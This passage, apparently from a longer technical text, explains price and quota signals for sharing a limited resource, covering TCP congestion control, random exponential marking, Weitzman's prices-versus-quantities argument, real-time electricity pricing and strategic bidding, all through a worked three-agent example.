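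Chiu and Jain proved that among linear rules that use only the one bit, the decrease must be purely multiplicative and the increase must include an additive part. A purely additive increase brings the shares together fastest.

The total eventually keeps swinging between about 6 and 12, so on average the senders use only about three-quarters of the capacity. Smaller steps and milder cuts would narrow the swings but slow the approach to the target. Chiu and Jain set the target at the load where waiting times begin to climb, which is below the load where packets get lost, so small overshoots do little harm.

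The result depends on every sender receiving the same bit at the same time, which Gorinsky and Vin (2002) call unrealistic in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*. Chiu and Jain left the effect of delay open. Their rule also moves senders toward equal shares, whereas the best division in the running example is unequal. Under the same assumptions, agents adding 1, 2 and 3 units per round would approach shares in those proportions, but something would have to keep agent 1 from adding 3.

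### The problem TCP turned out to solve

Engineers designed TCP largely by intuition, without a formula for the value of traffic. Chiang and colleagues describe how researchers later worked backwards from the protocols to the value functions that those protocols implicitly maximise.

The method starts from the rate at which a sender neither speeds up nor slows down. A Reno sender adds one packet to its window per round trip and halves the window after a loss. If T is the round-trip time, x the rate and q the fraction of packets lost, the average effects cancel when

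q = 3 / (2T²x²).

A price-taking agent chooses the rate at which one more unit is worth exactly its price, so the right-hand side can be read as the value of one more unit to the sender. Integrating it gives a total value of −3/(2T²x) plus a constant. For Vegas, the same reasoning gives q = w/x, where w depends on a protocol setting and the path's delay when its queues are empty. A Vegas sender therefore behaves as if it valued its rate at w ln x, like the agents in the running example.

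According to the main theorem, the system's equilibrium rates maximise the senders' total value if and only if no link carries more than its capacity and every link with a positive price is full. The theorem requires that each sender slows down as the sum of the prices on its path rises, and that each link's price is the same for every sender.

The network maximises total value, not total traffic. Chiang and colleagues report that raising every link's capacity by the same amount can reduce the total traffic carried, even though total value still rises. The value functions also contain unintended biases. For example, at the same loss rate, a Reno sender with twice another's round-trip time sends half as fast.

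The theorem fails when some senders react to losses and others to waiting times, because the same link then gives them different congestion signals. The system may have several equilibria, and none of them need maximise total value. At each equilibrium, however, no sender can gain unless another loses. Chiang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the fraction of the maximum total value that the senders achieve. It is the smallest slope divided by the largest among the functions that convert a link's congestion into each protocol's signal.

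### Sending a price in single bits

A link that calculates a price as an explicit number needs a way to deliver it. Athuraliya and Low's Random Early Marking, later called Random Exponential Marking (REM), does this with the ECN bit. A link with price p marks a packet with probability

1 − φ^(−p),

where φ is a constant greater than 1 that all links and senders know. The probability that a packet passes unmarked is φ^(−p). For a path with two links these probabilities multiply to φ^(−(p₁ + p₂)), so the prices add up without any link knowing the others' prices. The sender measures the fraction of marked packets m and recovers the total price as −log(1 − m), taking the logarithm to base φ.

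In the earlier example with two links, source A crossed both at a price of 1/8 each. If φ is 2, about 15.9 percent of A's packets carry a mark when averaged over many packets, so A calculates a total price of 0.25 and takes 4 units. A sample of 50 packets has about 8 marks on average, but the count varies. With 6 marks, A would estimate a price of 0.18 and take 5.4 units, and with 10 it would estimate 0.32 and take 3.1. A larger sample reduces this noise but takes longer to collect.

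REM also adds a small charge for packets in the queue to the usual price correction. If prices reach senders accurately, the system can then settle only when the queue is empty. While a queue remains, the price stays constant only if traffic is below capacity, and then the queue is shrinking. The price is a stored number, so it can be 0.5 even when no packets are waiting. *REM* (2001) presents separating the price from the queue length as the key idea, because the measure of congestion has to track the number of users, while the queue should not.

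Athuraliya and Low's *Simulation Comparison of RED and REM* compares REM with Reno senders on links running Random Early Detection (RED), a rule that marks more packets as the average queue grows. Ten senders shared one link, and ten more joined every 50 seconds until there were 40. Under RED the queue grew as senders joined, until the average wait was about 20 milliseconds, as long as the propagation delay. Under REM the queue stayed small apart from brief spikes, and the senders used more than 96 percent of the capacity. In another test, with propagation delays from 10 to 60 milliseconds, distant senders got less capacity under Reno, while shares under REM did not depend on distance. REM's inventors ran these simulations themselves, using a single link.

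### How delay limits the signal

Senders always react to old information, and the previous section showed that a delay of one round halves the largest safe price step. Low, Paganini and colleagues simulated the effect of delay with 50 long transfers over one link in *Linear Stability of TCP/RED and a Scalable Control* (2003). With a propagation delay of 40 milliseconds, individual windows rose and fell but their average was steady. At 200 milliseconds, the average and the queue both swung in a regular cycle. Making short web transfers 10 or 30 percent of the traffic hardly changed either pattern, so random traffic was not the main cause of the swings.

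In their mathematical model, the cycles come from instability in the protocol. This instability grows with delay and capacity, both of which lead to larger windows, as does having fewer senders. Engineers can tune RED to reduce the cycles, but only by accepting long queues.

Vinnicombe, in *On the Stability of Networks Operating TCP-like Congestion Control*, derives a condition that each sender can check for itself. Let B be an upper limit on the percentage by which a link's price rises when its traffic rises by one percent. The network is stable near its resting point if each sender's gain, the factor that sets how fast it corrects its rate, is at most

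1 / (B × its round-trip time).

A sender needs to know only its own delay and the common number B.

Under this condition, there is a tradeoff between using the capacity fully and reacting quickly. Suppose the price in the running example is (total use/12)^B. With B = 1, the agents settle at a total of 8.49 units, or 71 percent of the capacity. With B = 10, they settle at 11.27, or 94 percent, because the price stays low until the link is nearly full, but the permitted gain is one tenth as large as with B = 1.

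Vinnicombe concludes that ordinary TCP is prone to instability when windows are small, while Low and colleagues find instability when windows are large. The two analyses assume different links. In Vinnicombe's model, queues are short relative to propagation delays and prices depend on the flow rate, while in Low and colleagues' model, the RED price depends on an averaged queue. Vinnicombe proposes that a sender add a fixed 1/B to its window for each unmarked acknowledgement, instead of 1/window.

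*End-to-end congestion control for the Internet* (2001) similarly sought criteria that each end system could apply knowing only its own delay. In *Congestion control for high performance, stability and fairness in general networks* (2003), Paganini, Wang and colleagues designed one set of rules that combines high utilisation, short queues and stability for arbitrary networks and delays, in a model that treats traffic as a continuous flow. Vinnicombe's guarantee is local, so it covers only small disturbances. In *A Global Stability Result in Utility-Based Congestion Control*, Imer and Başar proved stability from any starting point for a modified REM whose price combines the multiplier with the queue length.

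Frequent marks became part of internet standards in January 2023, when the Internet Engineering Task Force published L4S, a design for low latency, low loss and scalable throughput. Under the older ECN standard a sender treats a mark like a lost packet, so links mark sparingly. An L4S link marks packets as soon as a very short queue forms, and senders slow down in proportion to the fraction marked. The American cable company Comcast began offering L4S to home customers in January 2025.

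L4S senders still have to share links with older ones. An L4S sender's rate varies roughly as 1/q, where q is the fraction of packets marked, and a Reno sender's as 1/√q. The standard for link sharing therefore makes the L4S marking probability proportional to the square root of the probability used for older traffic, which gives similar senders similar rates. Many other senders use CUBIC, which reacts mainly to losses, or Google's BBR, which estimates a path's bandwidth and delay. Because of this mixture of senders, the internet of 2025 and 2026 does not meet the theorem's requirement that everyone react to the same price.

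### Neighbours that trade shares

Every design so far relies on a link that meters the total. Ho, Servi and Suri removed that requirement in *A class of center-free resource allocation algorithms* (1980). The agents start with shares that add up to the limit. In each round, neighbours tell each other what another unit would be worth to them, and the one that values it less gives part of its share to the other. Xiao and Boyd (2006) studied how to choose the weights that determine how much is transferred.

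Suppose that agent 2 can communicate with agents 1 and 3, which can't communicate with each other. Each agent starts with 4 units, so another unit is worth 0.25 to agent 1, 0.5 to agent 2 and 0.75 to agent 3. In each round, each pair that can communicate moves twice the difference between its two values to the agent with the higher value. In the first round, agent 1 gives 0.5 units to agent 2, which gives 0.5 to agent 3.

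| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total use | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 12 | 8.32 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 12 | 8.54 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 4.10 | 4.83 | 12 | 8.67 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 4.17 | 5.48 | 12 | 8.81 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 4.05 | 5.89 | 12 | 8.84 |

The total is 12 in every round because one agent gains exactly what another gives up. A circuit breaker set at 12 would never trip, whereas under the price rule the total could exceed the limit before settling. The agents' figures all approach 0.5, the right price, although nobody calculates a price for the group.

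*Primal and Dual Approaches to Distributed Cross-Layer Optimization* (Johansson and Johansson, 2005) lists the conditions for convergence. A chain of neighbours must connect every pair of agents, neighbours must use the same weight in both directions, and the weights must be small enough, given how sharply the value curves bend. Logarithmic curves bend more and more sharply near zero, without limit, so no weight is safe from every starting point. For example, from shares of 0.1, 5.9 and 6, the rule above would take more than 19 units from agent 2. Ho and colleagues provide a procedure for finding a starting point from which shares never become negative.

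The method also depends on agents reporting honestly and on messages arriving reliably. If agent 3 adds 0.5 units but agent 2 never subtracts them, the shares add up to 12.5 and no meter detects the error. To guard against this, the giver can reduce its use before the receiver increases its own.

Johansson and Johansson combined share trading with link prices in a simulated wireless network of eight nodes. The links shared a fixed budget of a resource such as radio spectrum and traded it with their neighbours, while sources responded to congestion prices. One version had to finish trading before each price change, so trading had to be very fast. Another let prices settle first and then moved resources slowly, and it improved quickly at first but slowed near the optimum.

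### Agreeing on a price by averaging

Agents without a meter can also each keep their own estimate of the price and average it with their neighbours' estimates. In a simple version, each agent chooses its use based on its estimate, averages that estimate with its neighbours', and then raises the result if its use is above a nominal share of 4.

This comes close to the best division but does not reach it. If each neighbour's estimate has a weight of one third in the average and the correction step is 0.01, the agents settle at about 2.3, 4.1 and 5.6 units. The total is exactly 12, but their prices still differ, at 0.44, 0.49 and 0.54. This is because agent 1 keeps lowering its estimate while agent 3 keeps raising its own, and averaging only partly cancels these opposing corrections.

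To fix this, each agent also tracks the group's average excess. It starts with its own excess as its figure. In every round, it averages this figure with its neighbours' and adds any change in its own excess since the last round. The three figures always add up to the group's true excess, though no agent sees that sum. If the agents use these figures to correct their prices, they can settle only at a common price of 0.5. They reach it if the step is small enough, but unlike with share trading, the total can exceed 12 on the way.

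A common price matters even more if the agents pursue their own aims under a strict cap. Each agent can then take only what the others leave. The division (4, 4, 4) is an equilibrium because no agent wants less than its 4 units or can take more without breaking the cap. So is any other division that uses exactly 12 units. Game theorists call this a generalised Nash equilibrium because the actions open to each agent depend on what the others do. At (4, 4, 4), the agents have different shadow prices for the cap, namely 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the shadow price must be the same for everyone, the only equilibrium is (2, 4, 6).

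Yi and Pavel (2019), in *An operator splitting approach for distributed generalized Nash equilibria computation*, find equilibria of this kind through communication between neighbours. Each agent keeps a local copy of the multiplier and an auxiliary variable that helps the copies converge. The method covers games in which agents' values depend on one another's actions, if the shared limits are linear and the agents' incentives satisfy a monotonicity condition, which is used in place of concavity. In such games a common price does not guarantee the highest total value, because agents still ignore their other effects on one another.

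### How little the agents must send

Hurwicz studied the least information that any such process needs, as did Mount and Reiter in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1974). In their framework, someone proposes a message and each agent checks it against its own information. If every agent accepts the message, the outcome takes effect. The size of the message is the number of independent numbers it contains.

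Competitive trading among n people with L goods requires a message of n × (L − 1) numbers. The running example has three agents and two goods, capacity and money, so the message contains three numbers. These are the price and two of the three amounts, since the third amount follows from the total of 12. In exchange economies with suitably regular preferences, no decentralised process that always reaches an efficient outcome can use a smaller message. Jordan's uniqueness result, described in the opening section, builds on this minimum.

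These theorems require a smoothness condition because a sender could otherwise merge two numbers into one, and the count of numbers sent would no longer measure how much was communicated. For example, alternating the digits of 0.25 and 0.71 gives 0.2751. The theorems cover only the communication needed to check a proposed outcome, not the rounds of messages needed to find it.

Prices save nothing by this measure in the running example, because the agents could report their three weights instead. Prices do save something when nobody knows in advance that the value curves are logarithmic, because describing an arbitrary curve may take infinitely many numbers, while a price and the amounts still take three.

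Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices*, proved that any exchange of messages guaranteed to find the allocation with the highest total value must also reveal prices that support it. They assume that each agent knows only its own values, that those values do not depend on what others know or receive, and that agents follow the procedure honestly. Any measures needed to discourage lying would be additional.

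In the running example, suppose the messages end with the division (2, 4, 6). They leave open a range of possible value curves for each agent, and the division has to be the best one for every combination of those curves. The most agent 1 could gain from a third unit under any of its possible curves therefore cannot exceed the least the others could lose under theirs, because otherwise some combination would make the move worthwhile. Any number between these two figures is a suitable charge for the third unit, and anyone who has read the messages can calculate one. With the true curves, agent 1 would gain 0.41 and the others would lose 0.53, so the charge must lie between those amounts, as the price of 0.5 does.

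The supporting prices here are a single charge per unit, but in general they can differ between agents and assign a separate price to every combination of items. To find the best division of L different indivisible items between two agents whose values can take any form, the messages must reveal a price for each of the 2^L − 1 possible bundles. For 30 items, that is more than a billion prices. Nisan and Segal show that communication still grows exponentially with the number of items even if the goal is only to guarantee a larger share of the possible value than selling everything as one bundle would. When the items are identical, as units of computing time may be, agents can come arbitrarily close to the best total with exponentially less communication than the exact optimum requires.

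## Prices against quotas when the limit must not be broken

While the signal-setter searches for the right price, the three agents can trip a circuit breaker set at 12 units. A quota avoids this by fixing the amounts first. If each agent may take at most 4 units, total use is 12 from the first hour, whatever the weights are. But the quota divides the units less well, so the result is worth 8.32 instead of 8.84.

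### Moving the shares instead of the price

The signal-setter can improve the division without giving up the guarantee. In each round, every agent makes the best use of its share and reports what one more unit would be worth to it. The signal-setter then moves capacity towards the agents with higher reports:

new share = old share + step × (agent's report − average report)

Engineers call this primal decomposition. It works like the trading between neighbours in the previous section, except that the signal-setter collects all the reports. With a step of 4, the first four rounds are:

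| Round | Shares | Reports | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00, 4.00, 4.00 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 8.32 |
| 2 | 3.00, 4.00, 5.00 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.60 | 8.70 |
| 3 | 2.42, 4.09, 5.49 | 0.41, 0.49, 0.55 | 8.81 |
| 4 | 2.14, 4.11, 5.74 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.52 | 8.83 |

Boyd, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (2008) that every step of this procedure respects the limit. The agent reports the shadow price of its own share, which a firm that runs many machines on one allotment can find by solving its own planning problem. If a share is unworkable, for instance because the agent needs at least 3 units to run, Boyd and colleagues have the agent return a condition that rules out such shares in later rounds.

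As with neighbours' trading, the step must be small enough that no share becomes negative. Palomar and Chiang (2007) observe in *Alternative distributed algorithms for network utility maximization* that network researchers had mostly used prices and left the alternatives largely unexplored, although these differ in how fast they converge and how many messages they need.

An early form of the method came from economic planning. Kornai and Lipták (1965), in *Two-Level Planning*, split one large planning problem between a centre and multiple sectors. The centre allots resources, and each sector works out its best plan within its allotment, together with shadow prices for the resources. Their 1963 English mimeograph notes that several branches of Hungarian industry were already using mathematical programming to prepare their plans.

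Kornai and Lipták treat the exchange as a game. The centre chooses the allotments, the sectors choose shadow prices, and the payoff is the sum of the upper bounds that those prices place on the sectors' yields. The centre tries to raise the payoff and the sectors try to lower it. In the running example, agent 1 with a share of 4 has the bound

ln(1/p) − 1 + 4p.

The bound is 1.69 at a price of 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 1.39 (ln 4) at 0.25. An agent that lowers the bound as far as it can therefore names a price equal to what another unit is worth to it. Kornai and Lipták prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the value of the game equals the best total for the whole economy.

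Each side repeatedly responds to the average of the other's earlier moves, a method called fictitious play, rather than solving the game directly. The averaging is essential because the payoff is linear in the allotments. The centre's best reply to reports of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, for example, is to give agent 3 everything it can take, and only the average of many such lopsided replies makes a sensible plan.

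### Letting the agents trade their shares

If agents can sell parts of their shares, nobody has to collect reports. The economist J. H. Dales proposed such a system for pollution in 1968, in which the government would fix the total supply of "pollution rights" and a market would divide it.

Suppose each agent starts with 4 free permits, and each permit allows one unit of use an hour. At a permit price of 0.5, agent 1 sells 2 permits to agent 3, leaving the division at (2, 4, 6). Agent 1 gives up use worth 0.69 and receives 1, so it gains 0.31. Agent 3 pays 1 for use worth 1.22, so it gains 0.22. Under a charge of 0.5 per unit, the agents would have reached the same division but paid a total of 6 to the signal-setter. With free permits, the money stays among the agents, and who pays whom depends on the initial split.

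Trade works well only if a unit strains the system equally no matter which agent uses it. If each agent were also on its own branch line with a capacity of 4, the sale to agent 3 would overload its branch while the total stayed at 12. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas may then be more efficient than tradable ones, even when permits trade at ratios that reflect the expected benefits of each good. If the regulated goods' benefits are independent of one another, tradable quotas are never the most efficient choice.

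### What happens when demand jumps

Now suppose all three weights rise by half while the price is still 0.5. The agents take 3, 6 and 9 units, a total of 18. The right price is now 0.75. With the earlier price rule and a step of 0.05, the price rises to 0.8 in the next round and use falls to 11.25, but the breaker has already tripped. With a step of 0.01, use is still above 13 in the seventh round.

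Quotas have a weakness when a shock changes the best division of the 12 units. If only agent 2's weight rises, from 2 to 5, use at a price of 0.5 again reaches 18, but this time the best division changes too.

| Signal, set before the change | All weights rise by half | Agent 2's weight rises to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas of 4, 4 and 4 | Use 12, value 12.48 | Use 12, value 12.48 |
| Quotas of 2, 4 and 6 | Use 12, value 13.26 | Use 12, value 13.00 |
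| Tradable permits for 12 units | Use 12, value 13.26 | Use 12, value 13.93 |
| Price held at 0.5 | Use 18 | Use 18 |

The permits achieve the best possible value in both cases, provided the agents can trade before they act. If demand changes every hour but trades take a day, the agents must use the permits they held before the change, and the result is the one in the row above.

### Weitzman's argument

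A fixed price lets use vary too much and a fixed quota lets it vary too little. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which error costs more. He wrote about producing a good, and for a shared limit that good is restraint. The cost of restraint is the value that agents give up by using less, and its benefit is the damage they avoid. His argument rests on five premises:

1. The signal-setter must choose one price or one quota in advance and live with it for some time. If it could revise the signal continuously and agents responded at once, the choice would not matter.
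2. It does not know exactly what another unit is worth to the agents. The agents learn this before they act.
3. Agents who face a price take the amount that leaves them best off. Agents who face a quota keep to it.
4. The shocks to the agents' marginal value are independent of the shocks to marginal damage.
5. Near the planned amount, marginal value and marginal damage are straight lines, and shocks move them up or down without changing their slopes.

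Let v be the rate at which marginal value falls as use grows, d the rate at which marginal damage rises, and e an unexpected increase in marginal value. The best amount of use then rises by e/(v + d). Under a quota, use does not change at all. Under a price, it rises by e/v, which is too much. In both cases, the loss is half of (v + d) times the square of the error. Subtracting the loss under the price from the loss under the quota gives

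advantage of the price = e² × (v − d) / (2v²).

Averaging over all possible shocks replaces e² with the variance of marginal value and gives Weitzman's formula. The price is better if marginal value is steeper than marginal damage, and the quota is better if marginal damage is steeper. Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula because it hurts both instruments equally.

In the running example, v is about 1/24 near a total of 12, and the rise in all weights corresponds to an e of 0.25. The price therefore lets use rise by 6 units, as before. Suppose that marginal damage is 0.5 at 12 units:

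| Slope of marginal damage | Best total after the shock | Loss under the price | Loss under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/48 | 16.0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 1/8 | 13.5 | 1.69 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 12.02 | 179 | 0.003 |

The last row approximates a limit beyond which one extra unit causes a blackout. A straight line is a crude model of such a limit, but a better model would give the same conclusion, because a quota set at the limit keeps use there, while a price lets use exceed it. Weitzman's example is a shortage of specialised ball bearings, which leaves machines and materials idle all along the production line, so the loss far exceeds the value of the missing bearings.

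Weitzman also noticed that wrongly choosing prices can do great harm under more conditions than wrongly choosing quotas. The quota's advantage grows without bound as marginal damage becomes very steep or marginal value becomes nearly flat. The price can have a comparably large advantage only if both are nearly flat. Planners who are unsure of the slopes therefore have a reason to prefer quotas. If marginal value is extremely steep, agents take nearly the same amount at any price, and the choice hardly matters.

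Changing the fourth premise can strengthen the case for quotas. On a hot day, people want more power for cooling just when the heat reduces what a line can safely carry, and a price lets their use rise anyway. If demand instead tended to rise when the line could carry more, the correlation would favour the price.

Prices have an advantage over quotas when there are many independent agents. Quotas fix each agent's amount, so they cannot direct capacity to the agents who turn out to need it, as a price does. With more agents, the total also varies less relative to its average. If three agents each use 4 units on average with a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 1.7, or 14 percent of the average total of 12. For 300 such agents it is 17, or 1.4 percent of 1,200. The relative variation shrinks this much only if the agents' needs vary independently. If every agent's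 weight rises by half at once, the total overshoots by 50 percent however many agents there are.

Weitzman disputed the common claim that prices need less information, arguing that a planner needs the same knowledge to set the right price as to set the right quantities. The running example is a partial counterexample, because the right price depends only on the sum of the weights, while the right quotas depend on each of them. It is harder to dismiss his observation that companies almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting divisions maximise profit. He added that Ford and General Motors had tried such schemes on a small scale and dropped them.

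### Combining the two

The simplest way to keep use within the limit under a price is to leave a safety margin. To allow for all weights rising by half, the signal-setter would have to charge 0.75 from the start. In ordinary hours, the agents would then use only 8 units, for a total value of 6.41. Equal quotas of 4 units are just as safe and yield a total value of 8.32. With 300 independent agents, the comparison changes because a margin of four standard deviations takes up less than 6 percent of capacity.

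A price that is too low also creates the problem of who goes without. *Rationed price controls and "prices versus quantities"* (2022) gives an example in which rationing is inefficient and the best price without a formal ration is always higher than the price at which expected demand equals expected supply. This is another reason to err on the high side.

A quota can instead serve as a backstop that takes effect only when the price fails. Suppose agent 2's weight has jumped to 5 and the agents ask for 2, 10 and 6 units at a price of 0.5. Boyd and colleagues repair an excessive division by taking an equal part of the excess from each agent, here 2 units. This would leave agent 1 with nothing, which is infinitely bad under its logarithmic value, and Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that their repair can produce an unworkable division. Scaling all three requests down in proportion, as described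 earlier for overruns, gives the best division here, which is 1.33, 6.67 and 4 units. With either repair, the backstop works only if agents announce their use before they begin it, or if a device can cut them off faster than the damage occurs.

Weitzman mentions a two-tier price as an alternative but leaves it out of his comparison. For example, each agent might pay 0.5 per unit up to its share of 2, 4 or 6 and 5 per unit beyond it. After either of the shocks above, no agent would exceed its share, because another unit would be worth at most 1.25. Agent 2 would pay the higher rate only if its weight rose above 20. The two-tier price thus acts as a quota that agents can exceed by paying more, which is useful if the system can tolerate some excess but dangerous if it cannot.

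Permit markets can have a price ceiling and a price floor. At the ceiling, the signal-setter sells extra permits to anyone who wants them, and at the floor it buys permits back. With 12 permits and a ceiling of 0.6, the rise in all weights would take use to 15. A ceiling therefore suits a strict limit only if the signal-setter issues fewer permits than the true capacity and sells no more than the difference. A floor can't cause use to exceed the limit, since it can only reduce use. If all weights fell by half, the permit price would drop to 0.25, and a floor of 0.4 would bring use down from 12 to 7.5. A floor makes sense if use does some damage even below the limit, but otherwise it wastes capacity.

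### Electricity prices that change every five minutes

Electricity is a hard test for price signals because supply must match demand at all times. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) shows how a price meant to steady a grid can destabilise it. In the basic version of the model, a system operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one and sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level. Consumers respond by changing their demand, which changes the next price.

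Whether the price settles depends on elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when its price changes by one percent. The three agents together demand 6/p, which has an elasticity of 1, ignoring the sign. If producing another unit costs q/24 when total output is q, supply also has an elasticity of 1. When the price starts at 0.4, use is 15 and the next price is 0.625. Use then falls to 9.6 and the price returns to 0.4, so the cycle repeats forever. If the cost is 0.5 × (q/12)², supply is half as elastic and the swings grow, with the price going from 0.4 to 0.78 and then to 0.20. If the cost is 0.5 × √(q/12), supply is twice as elastic as in the first case, and the price settles.

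Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the system is stable if the ratio of consumers' elasticity to producers' elasticity stays below 1 at every price. As the ratio approaches 1, their upper bound on volatility grows without limit. The system can still be stable with a ratio above 1, since a block of demand that doesn't change with price can steady it. But devices that help people respond to prices, including batteries, raise the ratio.

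In the simulations, prices changed every five minutes over a day. Volatility was the sum of the proportional changes from one interval to the next. When only 7.5 percent of the usual price-insensitive demand remained, real-time pricing made the market 51 times as volatile. In a second case, with 70 percent of that demand remaining and different cost and value curves, it made the market 2.33 times as volatile. Replacing the operator's naive forecast with a weighted average of past demand did not make the system stable from every starting point once the ratio exceeded 1.05. The model leaves out the capacities of lines and generators, so it shows that prices can swing widely but not whether a particular line would overload.

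*Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes a field trial on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State that avoided the operator's guesswork by asking for bids. The trial ran from early 2006 to March 2007 and included 112 homes, divided evenly among fixed prices, time-of-use prices, real-time prices and a control group. Five municipal water pumps, two diesel generators and a small turbine also took part. Every five minutes, automatic controls submitted bids and a central market computed a price. Residents chose how far their thermostats and water heaters should respond, and could override the controls. The project deducted their electricity costs from an account, and residents kept whatever money remained.

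The market was meant to cap the power imported through a feeder, a local distribution line, at 750 kilowatts in some periods and 500 in others. It succeeded in all but one five-minute interval of the project year. Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate that peak load fell by 5 percent under the higher cap and 20 percent under the lower one. Homes on real-time prices moved some heating and cooling to the early morning, when power was cheapest, although their thermostats could not forecast prices. During the 500-kilowatt period, these homes used more energy for heating and cooling than the baseline, averaging 14.2 kilowatt-hours a day compared with 12.2.

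The bids explain much of this success. They showed in advance how much each device would use at each price, so the market could look for a price that would keep imports under the cap before an overrun occurred. In effect, it auctioned a fixed quantity every five minutes, like a permit market.

The homes' controllable appliances amounted to only about 75 kilowatts, while local generators supplied up to about 350 at the peak. The diesel generators' environmental licences allowed only about 100 hours of running a year, and the project kept within that limit by adding a premium to their bids. The feeder was virtual. The participants were in different places, and the project added up their loads as if they shared one line, so a breach of the cap could not have damaged anything.

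The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, later took part in a much larger project that began in 2010. BPA's *A Compilation of Success Stories* describes its use of similar price signals to coordinate demand across 11 utilities in five states, but because the booklet is a collection of successes, it is weak evidence about failures. The Olympic Peninsula trial, with about 28 homes on real-time prices, was also too small to test the instability that Roozbehani and colleagues describe. In their model, a small group of responsive consumers does little harm, but instability becomes a danger when a large share of consumers responds to the same price.

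## Agents that try to influence the signal, and payments for marginal effect

The price of 0.5 led the three agents to the best division only because each ignored its own influence on the price. With so few agents, this price-taking assumption is doubtful. Agent 3 takes half the capacity, so any change in its use moves the price.

The bidding scheme of Kelly and colleagues makes this influence easy to calculate. Each agent chooses a payment b and receives 12 × b/B units, where B is the sum of all payments, so the price per unit is B/12. Agents that take the price as given pay 1, 2 and 3. Suppose only agent 3 foresees how its payment affects the price. Its best payment is then 1.85, which lowers the price to 0.40 and gives it 4.58 units instead of 6. It gives up units worth 0.81 to it but pays 1.15 less. Agent 3 can get the same result under a posted price by holding its use at 4.58 until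 the price settles.

### When every agent foresees the price

Now suppose all three agents take their influence into account. An agent with weight w chooses b to maximise

w ln(12b/B) − b.

Paying a little more raises b, but it also raises B, which makes every unit more expensive. The agent stops when w/b − w/B = 1. If x is the amount it receives and p is the price, this is the same as

(w/x) × (1 − x/12) = p.

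A price-taking agent would stop at w/x = p. The extra factor makes an agent hold back, and the larger its share of the capacity, the more it holds back. Solving for the share gives x/12 = w/(w + B). The three shares must add up to 1, so

1/(1 + B) + 2/(2 + B) + 3/(3 + B) = 1,

which simplifies to B³ = 11B + 12. The solution is B = 3.77, for a price of 0.31.

| Agent | Use if price-taking | Use if all foresee the price | Payment | Value of the last unit |
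|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.52 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.16 | 1.31 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 5.32 | 1.67 | 0.56 |

Total use is still 12, because the scheme hands out exactly 12 units whatever the agents pay. The shares are distorted, since the last unit is worth more to agent 3 than to agent 1, but in this case the distortion only lowers total value from 8.84 to 8.79. The agents gain as a group because their payments drop from 6 to 3.77, at the expense of whoever receives the payments.

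The effect shrinks as agents become small relative to the whole system. With a hundred copies of each agent and a capacity of 1,200, an agent with weight 3 takes 5.99 units.

### The worst case

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, proved that this kind of foresight never lowers the group's total value by more than a quarter of its maximum. The theorem holds for two or more agents if each agent's value is concave, rises smoothly with every extra unit and is not negative when the agent receives nothing.

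The proof first shows that straight-line value curves are the worst case. An equilibrium depends only on the slope of each agent's value curve at the amount the agent receives, so replacing each curve with a straight line from zero with that slope leaves the equilibrium unchanged. This replacement can only lower the ratio of the value achieved to the best possible value.

Suppose one large agent values each of the 12 units at 1, so the best outcome gives it everything. If it ends up with a fraction s of the capacity, its condition above gives a price of 1 − s. The other agents are many and small, with almost no influence on the price, so those that still bid value a unit at about 1 − s. The group then achieves the fraction

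s + (1 − s)²

of the best total. This is lowest at s = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The large agent gets 6 units worth 6, the small agents get 6 units worth 3, and the total is 9 instead of 12. With only three agents, the same kind of calculation gives a worst-case loss of about 20 percent.

The theorem does not cover the running example's logarithmic values, because ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero. A percentage loss would also mean little for these values, because adding a constant to an agent's value changes the percentage but not what the agent does.

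The figure of one quarter also depends on capacity being fixed. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, replaced the fixed capacity with a cost that depends on total use and found a worst-case loss of about 34 percent of the best achievable surplus (value minus cost).

When agents in a network bid for each link separately, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose every agent needs two links, with capacities of 12 and 20. The second link divides all 20 units in proportion to payments, so some agent always receives more there than it can send through the first, and it could pay less without losing anything. But if nobody pays for the second link, nobody gets through, and any agent could then win the whole link with the smallest payment. Johari and Tsitsiklis solve this by letting an agent request capacity on a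 link without paying if nobody else pays for it. The bound of one quarter then holds for networks too.

### False reports and agents that ignore the signal

In the bidding scheme, an agent's payment acts as a report of its weight, and agent 3 gains by reporting 1.85 instead of 3. Charging for capacity can thus give agents a reason to understate their weights. When capacity is free, they have reason to exaggerate, whether a planner divides the units or a signal-setter moves shares towards the agents that report the highest values. If agent 1 always triples its report to the signal-setter while the others are honest, the shares settle at 4.5, 3 and 4.5.

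Some agents may not respond to the signal. If agent 1 ignores a posted price and takes 10 units, the price has to rise to 2.5 before the others fit into the remaining 2 units, with 0.8 for agent 2 and 1.2 for agent 3. The limit holds, but only because the two responsive agents make all the reductions. Total use also falls slowly. With a starting price of 0.5 and a step of 0.05, it is still above 14 in the fourth round. If agent 2 also takes 10 units, no price can bring the total down to 12, and only a device that cuts agents off can protect the resource.

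Payment rules can help only with agents that care about the payment. When such agents misreport or hold back because of the payment, they respond to how the charge is calculated.

### Charging each agent for its effect on the others

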